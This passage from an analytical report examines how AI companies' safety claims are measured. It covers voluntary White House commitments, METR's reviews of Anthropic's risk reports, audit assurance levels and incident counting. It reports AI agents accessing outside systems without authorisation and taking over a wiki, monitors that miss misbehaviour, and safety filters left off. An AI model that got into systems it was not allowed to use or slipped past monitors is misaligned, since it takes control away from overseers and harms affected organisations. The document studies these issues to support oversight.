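Misreading the scoring rules could explain part of the original score. For example, a contractor loses three points if it encrypts its data with software the government has not validated, and a respondent could easily assume that any encryption was enough. But it would take dozens of such mistakes to add up to 246 points. Misreading is an even weaker explanation for why the company left the old score in place for eleven months after the consultant's report, when it knew of a much lower figure.

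The Justice Department alleged that the Georgia Institute of Technology's score of 98 described a "fictitious" computing environment and not any system that held the sensitive information. The university's research corporation paid $875,000 to settle, without a finding of liability. AI companies face a similar choice between describing a model and describing the whole company, but a contractor has a direct reason to describe whatever makes it look good, because it needs a score on file to win certain contracts.

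Prosecutors pursue the worst cases, so a gap of 246 points is not typical. But the Defense Department's inspector general found in 2019 that contractors did not consistently put the required controls in place. These contractors are all scored against one list of requirements with fixed weights. AI companies have no such agreed list, so an inspector could not calculate a comparable gap for them.

### Promises to the White House

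Researchers checking AI companies' reported practices have mostly had to compare one set of public statements with another. Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on matters such as red-teaming, protecting model weights and labelling AI-generated content. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for evidence that the companies had kept these commitments.

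The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, taken word for word from the original text. A company received one point if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it met an indicator, and zero if the researchers found insufficient evidence or none. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analyses.

The average score was 53.3 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83.3 per cent), and Apple lowest, with four (13.3 per cent). Two researchers scored every company independently and disagreed on 117 of 480 decisions, or 24 per cent. Wang and colleagues attribute the disagreement to vague commitments and uneven documentation. Companies promised, for instance, to work on "protecting children". Meta received the point for its partnerships with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection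 of child sexual exploitation. The researchers had decided to credit constructive steps even when a company also did something that undermined them.

A commitment that did not fit a company could raise or lower its score. Companies that make no audio or images received full marks for labelling them, which helped to push the average for that commitment to 92.2 per cent. But eleven companies scored zero for protecting model weights, a commitment that suits some signatories poorly because they largely don't develop models. The paper gives two averages for this item, 17 per cent in the abstract and 22.9 per cent in the main text. The scores by company support the lower figure, because three companies met two of the three indicators and two others can have met only one each, which makes eight points out of 48.

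The commitments also differed depending on when a company signed. The first seven companies' commitments covered models more powerful than any then on the market, while those of the companies that joined in September 2023 covered models more powerful than each company's own best. A new model from a firm well behind the leaders could therefore fall under the second version but not the first.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have kept promises without publishing any evidence, and that only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. If the published statements are true, the scores are lower limits on what companies did, but the researchers could not check this. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, scored 74.4 per cent on average, compared with 40.7 per cent for the other ten companies. The members may have kept more promises, or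 they may employ more people to write about them.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has compared some of Anthropic's public statements with unpublished material. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on redacted and unredacted drafts, and on further evidence that Anthropic supplied in writing and in conversation. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of its models automating research with catastrophic results was very low. METR again received unpublished material, and concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim.

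Anthropic's next risk report, in August, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes METR's check of that claim as "relatively lightweight". The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report, so they could see what Anthropic had cut from the public version but could not search Anthropic's systems. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

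METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low. But some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led Jurkovic and colleagues to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold them, since details of what a monitor misses could help someone evade it. A reader of the public report would still have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring, even if every sentence in the report was true.

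METR's reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but for a different reason. They attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities and gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They considered the report "far from adequate" for ruling out misalignment with confidence. An index that recorded only "outside reviewer agrees that risk is low" would reward Anthropic's safety practice for something METR attributed largely to the models' weaknesses.

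Lowering Anthropic's rank because of the monitoring would be just as misleading. METR's finding corrects an impression that Anthropic's own publication created, and companies that have shown reviewers less might have larger gaps.

METR has since had much better access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that in October six METR staff began to use Anthropic's internal tools and systems on nearly the same terms as the company's own risk team, and that Anthropic gave up its veto over publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic kept the right to redact confidential information, but METR could reveal that it had made redactions.

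In the first results from that arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could speed up other AI developers. The drawback is that readers had to take more of METR's reasoning on trust, even though METR knew more than it had two weeks earlier.

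People disagree about how far to trust METR's checks on AI companies. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts AI company staff. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic. The AI Safety Index's definition of independence covers only financial and governance ties, not friendships.

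METR has nonetheless publicly criticised two of Anthropic's risk reports, which a reviewer beholden to the company would probably not have done. This suggests that METR has been candid so far, but it is weaker evidence of what would happen if a finding threatened an important release.

### What different audits could confirm

"Outside review" can thus mean reading a document for two weeks or working from a desk inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their findings mainly cover one system. At the higher levels, they accept less without checking and examine the whole organisation. The table applies these levels to practices like those in the questionnaires.

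| Level | Basis of the auditors' conclusions | A reported practice they might confirm |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely the company's information, mostly about a particular system | A model's filters block the dangerous requests in an agreed test |
| AAL-2 | More internal records, less reliance on statements, a view of the whole company | Contracts and payments match the company's list of outside testers |
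| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions, across all relevant systems and processes | No team runs models outside the system that logs their use |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception | The records that auditors saw are genuine and complete |

AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice. The proposal recommends it for advanced AI developers generally, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. Auditors cannot yet reach the top two levels because the necessary methods and organisations don't exist. This matters for questions about completeness, such as whether a company logs all internal use. Auditors can confirm at a lower level that a log exists, but to confirm that it is complete, they must look for activity that the company did not mention and may not have known about.

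An accurate finding can also go out of date within days as a company changes its models and software. Under the proposal, auditors would therefore state the conditions under which each conclusion holds and withdraw it automatically when those conditions change. They would also choose their own criteria instead of accepting the company's, and would disclose their financial relationships.

### The White House deadlines

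In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump in which they promised to hire auditors. The accord also covers internal controls and oversight by company boards. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it is voluntary. It originally set no dates.

Under deadlines the White House published on 3 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing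 their work. A company could therefore meet the December requirement to hire an auditor by signing a contract, even if no audit has been done.

The accord goes further than the White House commitments of 2023, which had no monitoring mechanism. But if each company writes its own minimum standards, the auditors at Google and at Meta may apply different standards. Chinese companies and Mistral are outside the accord, so several companies in the AI Safety Index would also have no auditor under it.

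### Two audited answers can still differ

People who distrust self-reports often propose audits, which would remove some of the errors. An auditor can find a department that the respondent forgot and report a detail that the lawyers would have deleted. In the earlier scoring example, Alder was 15 points ahead of Birch in practice but 9 points behind in the published table. Errors of knowledge and disclosure accounted for 10 points of that 24-point reversal. An audit that eliminated them would put Alder ahead by only 1 point rather than 15, because the two companies would still be interpreting the questions differently.

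An auditor checks a statement against a definition. In the logging example, one auditor could correctly certify Birch's "yes" and another could correctly certify Alder's "no". A buyer who compared the two certificates would still choose the company with less information about what its staff had typed. Auditing could even make matters worse if buyers took "audited" to mean that the answers were comparable.

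Financial audits avoid much of this because accountants work to shared rules. Two companies' audited profits are comparable when both had to record sales in the same way. A common definition would help with AI safety even without an audit, and in the example it would restore 10 points by itself. Audits and definitions therefore complement each other, although most of the money and political attention has gone to audits.

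Deeper access doesn't settle what a definition means, either. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR used the private report and extensive other data. It agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July had been low, but it also thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. METR says much of the evidence it saw for its broader assessment had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides were very uncertain about it.

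Anthropic lists updated thresholds for automating AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes since its previous risk report. An auditor who confirmed "threshold not crossed" in both February and August would therefore have confirmed it against a different threshold each time.

### Why more reported incidents can mean better reporting

Comparing incidents seems to avoid the problem of differing definitions, since a break-in either happened or did not. Fortune reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents by 16 October 2026. By then, Anthropic had described four incidents in which its models got into outside systems, and the UK's AI Security Institute had reported another from its own tests of an Anthropic model. A simple count of 19 against five makes OpenAI's record look almost four times as bad.

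OpenAI's 19 cases cover agent misbehaviour in general, while Anthropic's four all involve unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Either kind of list could omit a safeguard that staff had left off by mistake. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one such lapse, which lasted eleven months and which Anthropic disclosed in its risk report.

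Companies can also count the same events differently. UK AISI's single report covers nine of its 43 test runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Companies could count this as one incident or nine, depending on whether they count reports or runs.

The incident rate a company reports also depends on how widely it searches. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of its models' work and found three incidents. While collecting material for METR, it found a fourth in a group of transcripts the first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The first search gives a rate of about 21 incidents per million transcripts, and the last gives 0.008 per million. The models' behaviour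 had not changed, but the larger search included many kinds of work where an incident was unlikely.

Delays in disclosure also distort comparisons. Fortune's account dates most of OpenAI's 19 cases to May and June, so a chart by date of disclosure would place them months too late. Moody (2026) writes in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* that OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki, and that the company apparently knew this for many months before telling the public. A comparison made during those months would have left the incident out.

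A rough formula is

published incidents = actual incidents × share found × share published.

If a hypothetical company, Alder, has 20 incidents, finds 90 per cent of them and publishes all it finds, its total is 18. If another, Birch, has 60, finds 20 per cent and publishes a quarter of those, its total is three. OpenAI may deserve criticism for the 19 cases it listed as well as credit for listing them. Its total could reflect worse behaviour, more agents at work, a broader definition of an incident or more candour, and the total alone cannot show how much each contributed.

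Outsiders could estimate what share of its incidents a company has found by independently searching the same records. Suppose the company finds 12 incidents and an outside team finds ten. If eight appear on both lists, the company found 80 per cent of the outsiders' incidents, which suggests a total of about 15 (12/0.8). If only two appear on both lists, the company found 20 per cent, which suggests a total of about 60. The estimated total will be too low if both teams tend to notice the same obvious cases, but the method would still distinguish a company that found most of its incidents from one that found few, even if both reported 12.
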